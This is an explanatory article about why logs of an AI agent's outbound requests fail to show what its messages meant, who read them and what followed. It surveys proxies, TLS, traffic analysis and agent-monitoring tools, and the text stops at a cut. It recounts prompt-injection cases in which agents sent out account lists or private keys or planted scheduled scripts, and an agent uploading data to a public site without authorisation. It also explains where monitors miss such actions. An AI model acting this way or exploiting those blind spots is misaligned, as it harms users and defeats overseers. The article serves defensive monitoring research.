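# The semantic gap between logged network requests and what an AI agent's messages meant

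## What a log of outbound requests is, and what it leaves open

Software agents built on large language models send emails, post messages, fill in forms and pay for things on behalf of people and companies. Each of these acts leaves the agent's computer as an outbound request, a message over a network asking another system to do something. Organisations log these requests where traffic leaves their networks. The log can show when a request went out, to which system, and often the exact bytes it carried, but it does not establish what the message meant to whoever read it, who that reader was, or what happened as a result. In computer security, the semantic gap is the difference between what a low-level record shows and the higher-level facts someone wants to learn from it.

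### From a model's output to a request

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides an AI agent into three parts: a language model that reasons, a framework of tools that lets it act on other systems, and a control loop that passes prompts, tool calls and results between them. The model only produces text. Suppose a user asks an agent to answer a builder's email. The control loop gives the model the user's instruction and a list of available tools, such as one named "send_email" that takes a recipient, a subject and a text. The model then outputs a tool call, which is structured text that names the tool and fills in the three values.

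Ordinary program code then reads the values and adds what the mail service requires, such as the service's address and a secret key that identifies the account. It sends the result as a request in HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use and that many online services also accept from other programs. The code returns the service's response to the model as text, and the loop repeats. An agent that can run commands on its computer may instead write a short script that sends the request directly, and that request can look identical on the network to one sent through the tool.

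An invented and simplified exchange with a mail service would run like this, the request first and the response below it:

```
POST /v1/messages HTTP/1.1
Host: api.mail.example
Authorization: Bearer (secret key)
Content-Type: application/json

{"to": "site-team@builder.example",
 "subject": "Re: Thursday",
 "text": "Yes, go ahead."}


HTTP/1.1 202 Accepted
Content-Type: application/json

{"id": "msg_4471"}
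```

POST is the method, the general kind of operation the client wants. The path after it and the host on the next line make up the address. The remaining lines before the blank line are headers, which carry information about the message, here the sender's credentials and the format of the content. The payload, which is the content itself, follows the blank line. The response also has headers and a payload, and it starts with a status code. The code 202 means that the service has accepted the request for processing, not that it has delivered anything.

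A request's method, such as GET or POST, is limited evidence of what the request did. GET asks for a copy of something. Nottingham's *Building Protocols with HTTP*, guidance from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards, advises that handling a GET should not change anything significant, because software may automatically resend one that fails. POST has a much wider range of uses. *POST* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the section of the HTTP standard that defines the method, leaves its effect to the rules of the resource that receives it, and gives examples ranging from submitting the fields of a web form to posting a message to a mailing list. A form for newsletter sign-ups and a form for tips to the police can therefore receive requests of exactly the same shape. A POST may also change nothing, as when it carries a search query that fits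 badly into a web address, a use Nottingham suggests.

The vagueness is deliberate. Methods and status codes have general meanings that hold for every application, and Nottingham tells designers to put anything specific to their own application in the payload and headers. This lets common software, including the intermediaries that pass messages along, handle a request without understanding the application behind it. One proxy can therefore log traffic to thousands of different services, but its log doesn't show what those services do with the traffic. Even the status code may not reflect the application's own answer, because a proxy that demands a login, or a redirect, can produce a code that the client did not expect.

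### What encryption hides, and where a log comes from

Most of this traffic would be unreadable to anyone watching the network, because clients and servers usually encrypt HTTP with TLS (Transport Layer Security). The current standard, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), is designed to prevent eavesdropping, tampering and forgery even by an attacker who controls the whole network. A connection opens with a handshake. In the usual handshake, the client sends a ClientHello message containing a random number, the protocol versions and ciphers it supports, and its half of a key exchange. The server replies with its own half, and both sides use the two halves to compute keys that an onlooker cannot. The server then proves its identity with a certificate and a signature over the handshake. The client normally sends the HTTP request only after this, encrypted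 under the new keys.

Encryption covers the entire HTTP message, including the method, path, headers, payload and status code. An observer can still see the network addresses of the two machines, the timing, and the rough size of the message, because TLS does not hide the length of the data (IETF draft of the standard, 2024). The ClientHello also normally contains the destination's domain name in plain text, unless both sides use the extension described in the IETF's *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (March 2026), which encrypts the name. Someone watching the exchange with the mail service would learn that the agent's machine contacted api.mail.example at a certain minute and sent a few hundred bytes. They could guess that it was an email, but they would not see the recipient or the text.

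An organisation that wants the text can use a proxy, a program that passes a client's messages on to the server. TLS keeps data readable only at the two ends of a connection, so a TLS-intercepting proxy acts as one of those ends. The organisation first configures the agent's computer to trust certificates that the proxy issues. The agent's software then opens its encrypted connection to the proxy, which decrypts the request, can log it in readable form, and sends it to the real destination over a second encrypted connection.

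Such a proxy can produce an egress capture, which is any record of traffic made where it leaves an organisation's network or the agent's sandbox (the closed-off environment in which the agent runs). A device that only stores the encrypted packets at that point also produces an egress capture, but a much less informative one. The request log, meaning the entries the organisation keeps, may therefore hold anything from one line per request, with a time, a domain and a byte count, to every request and response in full.

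### The semantic gap in computer security

Even the fullest log, with every byte of the agent's email in readable form, leaves its reader with a problem that Chen and Noble (2001) described in another setting. In *When virtual is better than real*, they proposed moving a computer's operating system and applications into a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer, and running security services in the layer underneath. An intruder who takes over an operating system can switch off its logging, but has a much harder time reaching a log that a separate layer keeps. The drawback was what the paper called the semantic gap. A service in that layer can detect processor events and disk transfers, but not files or users. Chen and Noble pointed out that even checking whether a file system is intact is difficult without knowing how the operating system arranges files on the disk.

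"When Virtual Is Better Than Real" applies most directly here in its discussion of logging. A layer beneath the operating system can record a machine's activity without understanding the operating system's abstractions. It saves a snapshot of the machine and then every unpredictable event that follows, such as incoming network messages and the exact timing of interrupts, so that it can later replay the whole run. But an administrator needs that understanding to answer a question from the log, such as the paper's example, "What network connections caused the password file to change?" A tool that answers it may have to duplicate part of the operating system's logic to translate disk transfers into file operations. A complete and accurate log can therefore answer very little without outside knowledge.

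Chen and Noble also remarked that the translation gets harder, and perhaps impossible, if the intruder has modified the operating system. Jain, Baig and colleagues later treated this as a separate problem. In *SoK*, a survey presented at a security conference in May 2014, they complained that researchers were using one name for both problems and proposed separate names.

The "weak semantic gap" is the engineering work of building tools that recover high-level facts from raw memory. To list the programs running on a Linux machine, such a tool finds the start of the system's process list in memory and reads the bytes using the layout given in the source code. This is laborious because a new Linux kernel comes out every two or three months, and any release may change the layout. But according to the survey, the problem was largely solved.

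The "strong semantic gap" arises when the observed operating system is hostile. Linux keeps one record of its processes for listing them and another for scheduling them. Malicious code can remove itself from the list but stay in the schedule, so a tool that relies on the list will miss it. A hostile system could also swap two fields in a data structure after the tool has learned the layout. Jain and colleagues wrote that all existing solutions relied on the assumption that the observed system was benign, and they called the strong gap unsolved.

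Both problems have analogues in a request log. An engineer who meets an unfamiliar field in a payload lacks knowledge, which the service's documentation will often supply. Documentation doesn't resolve the problem of trust, which arises because the agent composed the message. If the agent was acting on a planted instruction or had something to conceal, the subject line "Weekly report" is weak evidence that the attachment is a weekly report.

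The information needed to interpret an agent's messages may never have passed through the log, a difficulty that the work on virtual machines mostly did not face. A good enough tool with full access to a virtual machine could in principle find out which programs are running, because that information is somewhere inside the machine. But what the builder understood by "Yes, go ahead" may depend on a phone call or an email from the week before, and if the log never captured it, no skill in reading the log will recover it. This seems to be the most important way in which the older term, "semantic gap", understates the problem when applied to an agent's messages.

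### Two gaps that share the name

Zheng and colleagues borrowed the term "semantic gap" to describe the gap between an AI agent's high-level intent and its low-level actions on a computer. In their example, a developer asks an agent to reorganise some code, but the agent reads a malicious instruction on a web page and plants a backdoor. A monitor inside the application records a successful tool call and a system-level monitor records a process writing to a file, but neither shows that the malicious instruction redirected the agent.

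One gap is between an agent's instructions and what its software did. A request log leaves open a different gap, between the request and its effects on the people who received the message and on anything else that changed. Either gap can be closed while the other stays open. If the user's instruction was "tell the builder yes" and the agent wrote "Yes, go ahead", the action matches the instruction, but it is still unclear what the builder now believes the user has approved. If an agent pays a stranger's invoice, the bank's records show the amount and the account, but nobody can say why the agent paid it.

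Investigating the two gaps also requires different evidence. For a mismatch between instructions and actions, an investigator would compare events on the machine with the transcript, which is the agent's own record of its instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results. For the outward gap, the investigator would need the earlier correspondence and systems of record, which are databases whose entries are treated as authoritative, such as a mail server's delivery log or a bank's ledger.

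### Meaning, audience and consequence

A request log leaves three matters open. One is what a message meant in the exchange it belonged to, that is, what the sender told or asked the recipient, or committed them to. If a builder had asked "Shall we start on Thursday?", the reply "Yes, go ahead" fixes a date. If the builder had just sent a revised quote, the same reply may accept a price. The payload is identical in both cases. The subject line, "Re: Thursday", suggests the first reading but doesn't rule out the second, since people often raise new business in an old thread.

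Audience means the people and systems that received a message or could read it. The log of the email to the builder contains a single address, site-team@builder.example. That address could be one foreman's mailbox, or a mailing list with thirty subscribers, including a subcontractor who was never supposed to hear about the job. The builder's mail system looks up who is on the list after the request has left the agent's organisation, and that organisation doesn't have the mail system's logs.

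The third thing a log leaves open is the consequence of a request, or what changed in the world because the agent sent it. Suppose an agent submits a hotel's booking form and the log shows status code 200, which means success. The server can return that code with a page that reads "Booking confirmed" or one that reads "No rooms left for these dates". Even if the page confirms the booking, a colleague may already have reserved a room by phone, in which case the agent has booked a second room that nobody needs. Identifying what the request changed requires a comparison with what would have happened without it, which a list of requests does not contain.

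Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, a message that clearly accepts a contract can end up in a spam folder. A thousand customers can receive a confusing message, and a few of them may act on it.

All three questions affect what the overseer, the human who must decide whether the agent's action was acceptable and what to do about it, has to judge. The overseer needs a sentence like "the agent accepted the builder's revised quote, and work began on Thursday", which an interpreter has to produce from the log entry. The interpreter may be a person or a program, and the choice is a fourth open question because different parts of the sentence depend on different knowledge. A network engineer can explain the code 202 but doesn't know which quote was being discussed. The colleague who was dealing with the builder knows about the quote but could easily take "202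 Accepted" to mean that the builder had accepted something. Only the builder's staff can say who reads mail sent to the site team. An overseer who receives only the finished sentence cannot tell which parts someone checked and which the interpreter guessed.

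## What each capture point records of a message or payment

An organisation can record the agent's email to the builder at several points. Each point produces a different record, and most of the records contain neither the builder's address nor the words "Yes, go ahead."

### Five records of one email

The flow record, a summary of one network connection that routers and firewalls can keep, has the least detail. It gives the connection's start and end times, the two machines' network addresses and port numbers, and the number of packets and bytes sent in each direction. Programs often reuse a connection, so one flow record may cover one email or many. The destination address may not identify the mail service, because many services use content-delivery networks, whose machines relay traffic for many unrelated sites. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) presents a program for finding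 unapproved AI agents on Windows laptops. Because of this address sharing, the program could match a shared address to an AI provider only while Windows kept the provider's name in its cache of recent look-ups, which was one to five minutes.

A device that inspects the TLS handshake can add the domain name, api.mail.example, unless both sides encrypt it. It can also fingerprint the client using methods such as JA3 and JA4, which reduce the options in the ClientHello to a short code that characterises the software library that made the connection. A browser and a Python script will usually have different codes, but two Python scripts that use the same library will usually share one.

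A web proxy normally writes one line per request to an access log. What that line contains depends on whether the proxy decrypts the traffic. These two invented entries record the same email:

```
09:14:07  10.0.4.17  CONNECT  api.mail.example:443                  200
09:14:07  10.0.4.17  POST     https://api.mail.example/v1/messages  202
```

The upper line comes from a proxy that passes encrypted traffic through without decrypting it. CONNECT is the client's request for a tunnel to the mail service, and the code 200 means only that the tunnel opened. The line would look the same if the mail service had then rejected the email. The lower line comes from a proxy that decrypts the traffic. It shows that the agent submitted something to the service's message endpoint and the service accepted it for processing, but the recipient and the text are in the payload, which an access log leaves out.

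A TLS-intercepting proxy with full-body capture stores the headers and payloads of the request and the response. Software on the agent's machine can record the same text before encryption, along with facts that never reach the network, such as which program sent the request and which files it had opened.

| | Flow record | TLS metadata | One-line log, decrypting proxy | Full-body capture | Agent's machine |
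|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Start and end of connection | Handshake and each packet | Each request | Each request and response | Each event on the machine |
| Destination | Network address and port | Usually the domain name | Full web address | Full web address | Network address; web address if the tool reads the request |
| Size | Total per connection | Each encrypted packet | Usually bytes per request | Exact content length | Exact, if the tool reads the request |
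| Operation | No | No | Method and path | Method, path and payload fields | Program and tool call |
| Text | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the tool reads it |
| Recipients | No | No | No | Addresses as written | Addresses as written, if the tool reads them |
| Response | Byte count | Packet sizes | Status code | Status code and content | Content, if the tool reads it |

A payment leaves the same kinds of trace as a message. If the agent pays an invoice through a card service, the flow record and the TLS metadata show that it contacted the service, and the access log may show a POST to a path such as /v1/payments. Only the body contains the amount, the currency and the payee. The body often identifies the card by a token that only the card service can match to an account, so even a complete capture may not show whose card was charged.

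### How a proxy obtains readable text

The organisation sets up interception before the agent sends anything. It creates a private certificate authority, a body that signs certificates to confirm which domain they belong to, and adds it to the list of authorities that the agent's machine trusts. It gives the proxy the authority's signing key, or a subordinate key, and directs the machine's web traffic to the proxy.

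When the agent's software tries to connect to the mail service, its ClientHello arrives at the proxy. The proxy reads the name api.mail.example from it, opens its own connection to the real service and checks the service's certificate. It then makes a new certificate for api.mail.example, signs it with the organisation's key and presents it to the agent's software. The software checks that the name matches and that a trusted authority signed the certificate. Both checks succeed, so it completes the handshake.

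The proxy now has two TLS sessions with separate keys, one with the agent's software and one with the mail service. It decrypts the email with the first session's keys and encrypts it again with the second's. Between those steps, it holds the whole request unencrypted in memory, where it can copy the request to a log, apply rules to it or block it. It handles the response the same way in the opposite direction.

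The logged copy of the request includes the secret key in the Authorization header, so anyone who can read an unredacted log can send email as the agent until somebody replaces the key. Most logging systems can strip such headers, and an organisation that stores full bodies has a strong reason to turn on this feature.

### Requests that the log lacks

Many proxies don't store request or response bodies unless an administrator turns this on. Those that do often keep only the first part of a large body, so the record of an email may include all of its text but only half of an attached spreadsheet. Redaction rules remove other parts. PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, forbids merchants to keep a card's verification code once the bank has authorised the payment, and requires them to make stored card numbers unreadable. An interpreter can work with these omissions if the log marks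 them. Unmarked omissions are more dangerous because an empty field could mean either that the agent sent nothing or that the logging software removed what it sent.

An application that uses certificate pinning accepts only certificates or keys that its developers have listed, so it rejects the proxy's certificate even though the computer trusts the authority that issued it. The organisation can block such an application or exempt it from decryption, but an exempt connection leaves only TLS metadata. Organisations also commonly exempt banking and health sites to protect their employees' privacy, so a payment made on a bank's website may appear as a domain name and a byte count. Scripts that an agent writes can also fail to connect through the proxy. Python's popular "requests" library, for instance, comes with its own list of authorities and rejects the proxy's certificate until somebody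 adds the organisation's authority to the list.

A hosted connector leaves a larger gap. Suppose the agent, or at least its email tool, runs on an AI company's servers, and the user has given that company permission to use their mailbox. The request to send the email then goes from those servers to the mail service and never crosses the customer's network exit. A full-body capture at that exit might contain the user's instruction "Tell the builder yes" and the assistant's reply that it has done so, but not the email. The AI company's logs may contain the request, and the mailbox's sent folder should hold a copy of the message. Installing software on the user's laptop doesn't help either. Canale and Soulis excluded agents that run entirely in a provider's cloud from the scope of their detector, because such agents leave nothing on the laptop to find.

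Canale and Soulis also explain that a network device receives a connection but not the program that opened it, so an approved application and an unapproved script that call the same service can look alike in the network log. They call two programs "behavioural twins" if they act the same way but belong to or contact different services. In their tests, two simple detection rules based only on running programs and open connections flagged every harmless twin as an agent. If a person and an agent share a machine and a mail account, an investigator may need evidence from the machine to tell which of them sent an email.

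### What encrypted traffic reveals by itself

An observer can see the sizes and timings of encrypted traffic without decrypting it. Canale and Soulis collected results from four studies of what can be inferred from these when people or programs talk to language models. One study reconstructed 27% of an AI assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 53%. Another achieved an F1-score of 0.866 in identifying which agent produced the traffic. The F1-score combines how often an identification is right with how many of the true cases are found. Canale and Soulis also report a balanced accuracy of 97.7% for recognising which model was in use. The studies support narrower claims than these figures suggest.

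The 27% and 53% figures come from *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024). Models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and many services sent each token as soon as it was ready. Encryption hid the letters but not the length, so packet sizes revealed the number of characters in each token. Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to reconstruct sentences from these lengths. The results are educated guesses, because even a sentence with two unknown nouns, one of four letters and one of five, has nearly 800,000 grammatical completions.

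Weiss and colleagues' preprint, whose headline figures are about two points higher, includes a breakdown showing that these figures apply only to the opening segment of each response, roughly its first sentence. The method closely reconstructed 5.5% of complete responses, compared with 29% of opening segments, and got the topic right for 38%, compared with 55%. The threshold for a correct topic was also generous, because the researchers counted any guess that scored above 0.5 for similarity in meaning to the real text. They counted a guess that alcohol harms sleep patterns as correct when the real sentence was about liver function.

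Other methods need less information than the length of each token. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers on packet sizes and timings to detect conversations about a chosen topic, and tested them on 28 models. For many of the models, every conversation that a classifier flagged as about a sensitive topic, such as money laundering, really was about it, even with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each relevant one. But at that setting the classifier found only 5 to 20% of the relevant conversations. This could be very useful to a government looking for people to investigate, but an overseer who has to judge one particular email is unlikely to detect anything with it.

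The score of 0.866 comes from *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well a classifier could tell apart 50 agents included in its training data. The researchers trained it on conversations designed to trigger each agent's main function, because they expected an email-writing agent that answers a casual health question to leave no distinctive pattern. The classifier also sorted traffic into five types of behaviour with 94.1% accuracy. With such a classifier, an observer could learn that someone was probably using a certain agent to search the literature or generate an image.

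Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) extended such tests to 60,000 conversations with ten models and 2,838 runs by groups of agents in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. Like the earlier tests, these identified categories, in this case the type of task and the model in use. They could still detect the type of task from the traffic of a single agent in a group, and rewording the prompts weakened the signs of which model was in use without removing them.

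*NetEcho* (2025) makes the strongest claim to the contrary. It describes a system that combines traffic analysis with a language model's reasoning and refines its reconstruction over several rounds, and it reports recovering both users' prompts and models' responses with an average success rate of 95%. How much this matters for evidence depends on what counts as success, and Weiss and colleagues' example of the liver shows how far a successful reconstruction can be from the original. A language model also produces fluent text whether or not the traffic determines the words, so a reconstruction's fluency is not evidence that it is accurate.

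These methods can learn less from an email sent to a mail service than from a chat. The email usually leaves as a single request, without a stream of tokens, so the observer has little more than its total size. The replies "Yes, go ahead." and "No, not ready." are both 14 characters long and would produce encrypted requests of the same size at the same domain. Even an observer who correctly guessed that the topic was building work would not know which one the agent had sent. If the model's service streams the tool call to the agent, the text does travel as a stream, and an attacker might try these methods there. But a guessed topic doesn't reveal the recipient, amount or date, or whether the message was a refusal or an acceptance.

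### Joining the model's words to the machine's actions

Capture on the agent's own machine avoids both the guesswork and the proxy. AgentSight, a monitoring program by Zheng and colleagues, uses eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the operating system's kernel. One eBPF program attaches to the encryption library functions that encrypt outgoing data and decrypt incoming data. It copies the agent's traffic with its model while the text is readable, so AgentSight needs no substitute certificate. A second records what the agent and its descendant processes do on the machine, such as starting programs, opening files and making connections.

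AgentSight then uses three clues to match each action to the model response that led to it: whether the agent started the program that acted, directly or through other programs; whether the action came shortly after the response (within 100 to 500 milliseconds); and whether a file name, web address or command from the response reappears in the action. For the builder's email, the trace would start with the model's tool call, including the address and the text, and continue with a connection to the mail service a moment later. Another language model then reads the joined trace and reports anything suspicious.

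In one test, Zheng and colleagues told an agent to download and build a software project whose instructions led it to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and condensed them into 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal. In another test, AgentSight detected a research agent that kept repeating a web search with the same wrong arguments. In a third, 3,153 condensed events from six programming agents showed that they were delaying one another by locking shared files.

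These demonstrations used chosen cases and reported no rate of missed attacks or false alarms. Over three runs of each task, AgentSight slowed an agent by 3.4% when studying a code repository, 4.9% when writing code and 0.4% when compiling. The average of 2.9% is consistent with the paper's headline figure of "less than 3%", although two of the three tasks exceeded that.

The time window misses actions that come late. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a malicious script and sets the computer's scheduler to run it every hour. By the time the script runs, the agent may have exited, and the scheduler that starts the script is not one of the agent's descendants. AgentSight would therefore miss the connection both by timing and by process ancestry. It would also miss the connection for a harmless script that emails the builder a reminder next Friday.

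AgentLoupe gives each exchange with the model a numbered label inside the kernel. A program inherits the label of the program that started it. When a labelled program writes a file, the file gets the label, and so does any program that later opens or runs the file. In the scheduler test, the label passed from the original request through the script to the network connection that the script eventually opened. In a second test, an agent wrote a malicious instruction into a file of standing guidance, and an agent in a later session read the file and obeyed the instruction. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file.

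AgentLoupe's labels slowed agents by 4.5 to 8.0% on Bao and colleagues' three tasks, while AgentSight slowed them by 1.7 to 4.5% on the same machine. Labels can also spread too far, so that an agent appears responsible for everything that touched a file it once wrote. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label with each independent prompt, but Bao and colleagues have not measured how often labels are wrong or missing. AgentLoupe also cuts off each captured piece of traffic at about 128 kibibytes. It flags the incomplete pieces, a precaution that truncated proxy logs also need.

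Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, focused more on what an agent's transcript omits. They ran agents inside a small virtual machine and recorded the programs, files and network hosts that each agent and its subprocesses used. In their example, an agent follows a tampered set of instructions and runs a script called "sync_cache.sh". The transcript shows only a single command that finished successfully, but the system's records show that the script opened the user's private login key and then connected to an outside server.

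Bühler and colleagues tested AgentSpy's security rules on 50 runs, half of them with planted instructions. The agent carried out the planted attack in 18 runs, and the rules caught 14 of those and raised no false alarms in the other 32. In all four misses, the script added an attacker's address to a project's list of places it sends code. No rule applied because nothing left the machine during the run, and the harm would come only if the agent later sent code to that address. They found no significant slowdown from monitoring, but run times varied so much that comparing ten monitored runs with ten unmonitored ones could reveal only a large one.

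AgentSpy's reports list the hosts an agent contacted but not the text it sent them. AgentSight and AgentLoupe record text, but mainly from the agent's conversation with its model. A tool call in that conversation is an instruction to send an email, and the code that carries it out may add a signature, drop an attachment or fail. To establish what the sent email contained, an investigator would still want the request to the mail service, captured by a proxy or by the same hooks in the encryption library.

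### What the joined records still lack

Joined records can show that the agent's program contacted the mail service because the model had called for an email. The model's output may include a reason, but an agent's stated reasoning is limited evidence of why it acted. These tools mostly trace effects on the agent's machine. They can follow the email as far as the outgoing connection and perhaps record the service's reply, "202 Accepted". They can't show who at the builder's firm read the email or whether work began on Thursday.

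Bühler and colleagues recount a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. An agent already had the correct data on its own machine, but uploaded it without authorisation to a public paste service, a website where anyone can post text, because its browser tool needed a web address to cite. A full capture of that request would contain every byte of the data and the address of the resulting page. It would not show whether anyone opened the page before it was removed, or whether a search engine had copied it. Any evidence of that would be in the records of the paste service or of whoever made the copy.

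### Choosing what to capture

How much an organisation needs to record depends on the question it wants to answer. Flow records or TLS metadata are enough to show whether an agent contacted a service it should never use, or moved gigabytes of data overnight. Counting how many emails the agent submitted and how many the service refused requires the access log of a decrypting proxy. Finding out what the agent wrote, to which addresses, or how much it offered to pay requires request bodies, which then need decoding. Only capture on the machine is likely to settle which program sent a message or which instruction prompted it.

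Recording more of each request takes much more storage. Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 requests a day. At 200 bytes a line, an access log takes 20 megabytes a day. If each request and its response together average 50 kilobytes, full capture takes 5 gigabytes a day. Traffic with the model can grow even faster, because many agents resend the entire conversation at every step. A conversation that grows by 4 kilobytes a step is 200 kilobytes long after 50 steps, but the 50 requests add up to about 5 megabytes.

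The loss of privacy is harder to measure. Full bodies contain the words of people who never agreed to the monitoring, such as the builder's staff, whose earlier messages may be quoted in the agent's reply. Metadata can also reveal private information. Zhang and colleagues guessed simulated users' occupations from the mix of agents they relied on, and the right one of 12 categories was among their top three guesses 73.9% of the time. Canale and Soulis only wanted to know which agents were present, so their detector never opens prompts or files, and it records that a secret key exists but not its value.

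If an organisation's agents can make commitments on its behalf, varying the level of logging by service seems more sensible than using one level for all traffic. The organisation could keep access-log lines for every request and store bodies only for services through which an agent can send messages, submit forms or pay. It could strip secret keys and card numbers on arrival, and delete the bodies after a fixed period unless someone has opened an inquiry. The period should be long enough for complaints to arrive, since a builder who misread an email may not object until the invoice is due.

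## Decoding a logged request into the act it asked for

A full-body capture gives an interpreter every byte of a request, but services design their requests for programs to read. Decoding applies the rules of the protocol and the service to turn the payload into readable content and a named operation. The email to the builder needed almost no decoding because its fictional mail service took the recipient and the text as plain fields, which many real services don't do.

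The three requests below are invented, but they follow the formats that Google, Slack and Stripe publish for their APIs (the requests a service accepts from other programs). Request A is an email, request B is a post in a workplace chat, and request C concerns a card payment. The examples omit most headers, including the secret keys, and the line breaks in request A's long field are only there to fit the page.

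```
REQUEST A (invented)
POST /gmail/v1/users/me/messages/send HTTP/1.1
Host: gmail.googleapis.com
Content-Type: application/json

{"raw": "VG86IHNhbGVzQHN1cHBsaWVyLmV4YW1wbGUNCkZyb206IGJ1eWVy
         QGNsaWVudC5leGFtcGxlDQpTdWJqZWN0OiBSZTogUmV2aXNlZCBw
         cmljZQ0KDQpXZSBhY2NlcHQgeW91ciByZXZpc2VkIHByaWNlIG9m
         ICQ0OCw1MDAgYW5kIHdpbGwgc3RhcnQgb24gTW9uZGF5Lg"}

REQUEST B (invented)
POST /api/chat.postMessage HTTP/1.1
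Host: slack.com
Content-Type: application/json

{"channel": "C7Q2M4K9X", "text": "All clear, go ahead."}

REQUEST C (invented)
POST /v1/payment_intents HTTP/1.1
Host: api.stripe.com
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

amount=4850000&currency=usd&payment_method=pm_7Hd2
&capture_method=manual&confirm=true
```

### Request A: an email packed into one field

The payload of request A is JSON, a text format made of named fields and their values. This payload has a single field, "raw". According to Google's *Create and send email messages*, this field holds the entire email, encoded in base64url.

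Base64url represents any sequence of bytes using 64 characters that are safe in web addresses: the letters, the digits, the hyphen and the underscore. Each character stands for a number from 0 to 63, which takes six bits, so four characters carry the 24 bits of three bytes. The field in request A begins with "VG86". In the table given by Josefsson (2006), in *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings*, these characters stand for 21, 6, 60 and 58. In binary, that is 010101 000110 111100 111010. Regrouped into eights, the same bits are 01010100 01101111 00111010, which are the codes for "T", "o" and a colon. A program that repeats this for the rest of the field gets:

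```
To: sales@supplier.example
From: buyer@client.example
Subject: Re: Revised price

We accept your revised price of $48,500 and will start on Monday.
```

The next set of rules is the email format, which Sanooei describes in *Gmail API* as a block of headers, a blank line and then the body. A real email would have more headers than this one. A reply should have "In-Reply-To" and "References" headers, which identify earlier messages in the conversation but don't contain them. An interpreter can use these headers to work out where to look for the revised price.

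Longer emails use MIME, the standard for dividing an email into parts. An attachment is one of these parts, usually with its own base64 encoding, so a program has to decode the outer field, split the email and then decode the attachment. An email can also carry its text twice, once as plain text and once as HTML, the format of web pages. Most mail programs display the HTML version, which may differ from the plain text. A decoder that prints only the plain text could therefore report a sentence the recipient never saw.

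Encoding also interferes with searching. A search of the stored payloads for "48,500" will not find request A, and a redaction rule for card numbers will miss one inside the "raw" field. Josefsson warned that base encodings visually hide recognisable information, such as passwords, but give it no real protection.

The address identifies the operation. A POST to "messages/send" is a request to send the email, while a POST to "drafts" with the same encoded text is only a request to save a draft. A later request can send that draft by giving its identifier, without including the text. The "me" in the path stands for whichever mailbox the secret key gives access to. Once the logging system has removed the key, the "From" line is the best remaining clue to whose mailbox it was, although the agent's software wrote that line.

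### Request B: a method name and an identifier

Slack puts the name of the operation in the URL. Slack's *chat.postMessage method* describes this one as posting a message to a public channel, a private channel or a direct conversation. The payload is already readable. Slack also accepts the same post as form data, which would appear in the log as "channel=C7Q2M4K9X&text=All+clear%2C+go+ahead." A decoder has to recognise both formats as the same act, and it can tell which format was used from the Content-Type header.

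The value "C7Q2M4K9X" is an identifier that Slack assigned to a channel. In Slack's examples, identifiers start with C for both public and private channels, D for direct conversations, and U for users. So the request alone doesn't show whether the channel is open to the whole company. Finding out who is in it requires Slack's membership records.

If a request contains both "text" and "blocks", which are structured pieces of layout such as paragraphs and buttons, Slack shows the blocks as the message and uses "text" only as a fallback in notifications. Screen readers read "text" aloud and skip the blocks. If request B had included a block that read "Hold until the inspector signs", most people who opened the channel would have seen an instruction to wait, while a colleague who used a screen reader or only glanced at the notification would have been told to go ahead. A decoder that always extracts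 "text" would report the wrong message to the overseer, because it would miss the instruction that most people saw.

Other optional fields change how the post appears. With the right permission, an app can set "username" and "icon_url" so that its message appears under another name and picture. Slack also cleans up links and attachments, and it cuts off messages longer than 40,000 characters. Its response contains the message as its servers parsed it, with the warning "Your message may mutate." If the log includes responses, they are better evidence than the requests of what appeared in the channel.

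### Request C: seven digits and a currency

Stripe's *Create a PaymentIntent* documents the address in request C. A PaymentIntent is Stripe's record of a payment that a business wants to collect. Request C asks for money from the card behind the token "pm_7Hd2", and the money would normally go to the business that holds the secret key. Someone who sees the word "payment" in a log of an agent's actions may well wrongly assume that the agent was paying.

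The amount is in the currency's smallest unit. For US dollars that is the cent, so 4850000 means $48,500.00. A reader who read the digits as dollars would report a payment of $4.85 million. With "currency=jpy", the same digits would mean ¥4,850,000, because the yen has no smaller unit in use.

To decode a logged amount, a program needs more than a list of how many decimal places each currency has, because Stripe's *Supported currencies* has exceptions. The Icelandic króna no longer has a smaller unit, but Stripe still requires two extra zeros so that older software keeps working. The Ugandan shilling appears both in the list of currencies without decimals and among the exceptions that need the zeros. The exception comes with an example (500 means 5 shillings), so it is probably the rule to follow, and a program that used only the list would then be wrong by a factor of 100.

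Other payment companies have different rules. Datatrans' *currency codes* treats the króna as having no decimals and gives the Kuwaiti dinar three. Tazapay's *Decimal Currencies* specifies two decimals for every currency. The digits 4850000 can therefore mean:

| Currency | Service | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| US dollar | Stripe | $48,500.00 |
| Japanese yen | Stripe | ¥4,850,000 |
| Japanese yen | Tazapay | ¥48,500 |
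| Icelandic króna | Stripe | 48,500 krónur |
| Icelandic króna | Datatrans | 4,850,000 krónur |
| Kuwaiti dinar | Datatrans | 4,850.000 dinars |

At Chargebee, a billing service, the unit also depends on whether the customer has turned on a feature for prices with more decimals. This is an account setting, so the amount may be uncertain even with the complete request and the correct documentation.

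A card payment has two steps: authorisation, in which the card's issuer reserves the money, and capture, which collects it. Stripe's *Place a hold on a payment method* explains that manual capture requests only the authorisation. Request C contains the field "capture_method=manual", so it is an instruction to Stripe to hold $48,500.00 on a card. Collecting the money would take a later step.

The POST is a request to reserve $48,500 only because it includes "confirm=true". Stripe sets this field to false by default, and without it the same POST to the same address would create a PaymentIntent but not reserve any money on the card. An access log would show the same line in both cases.

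### Content that is not in the request

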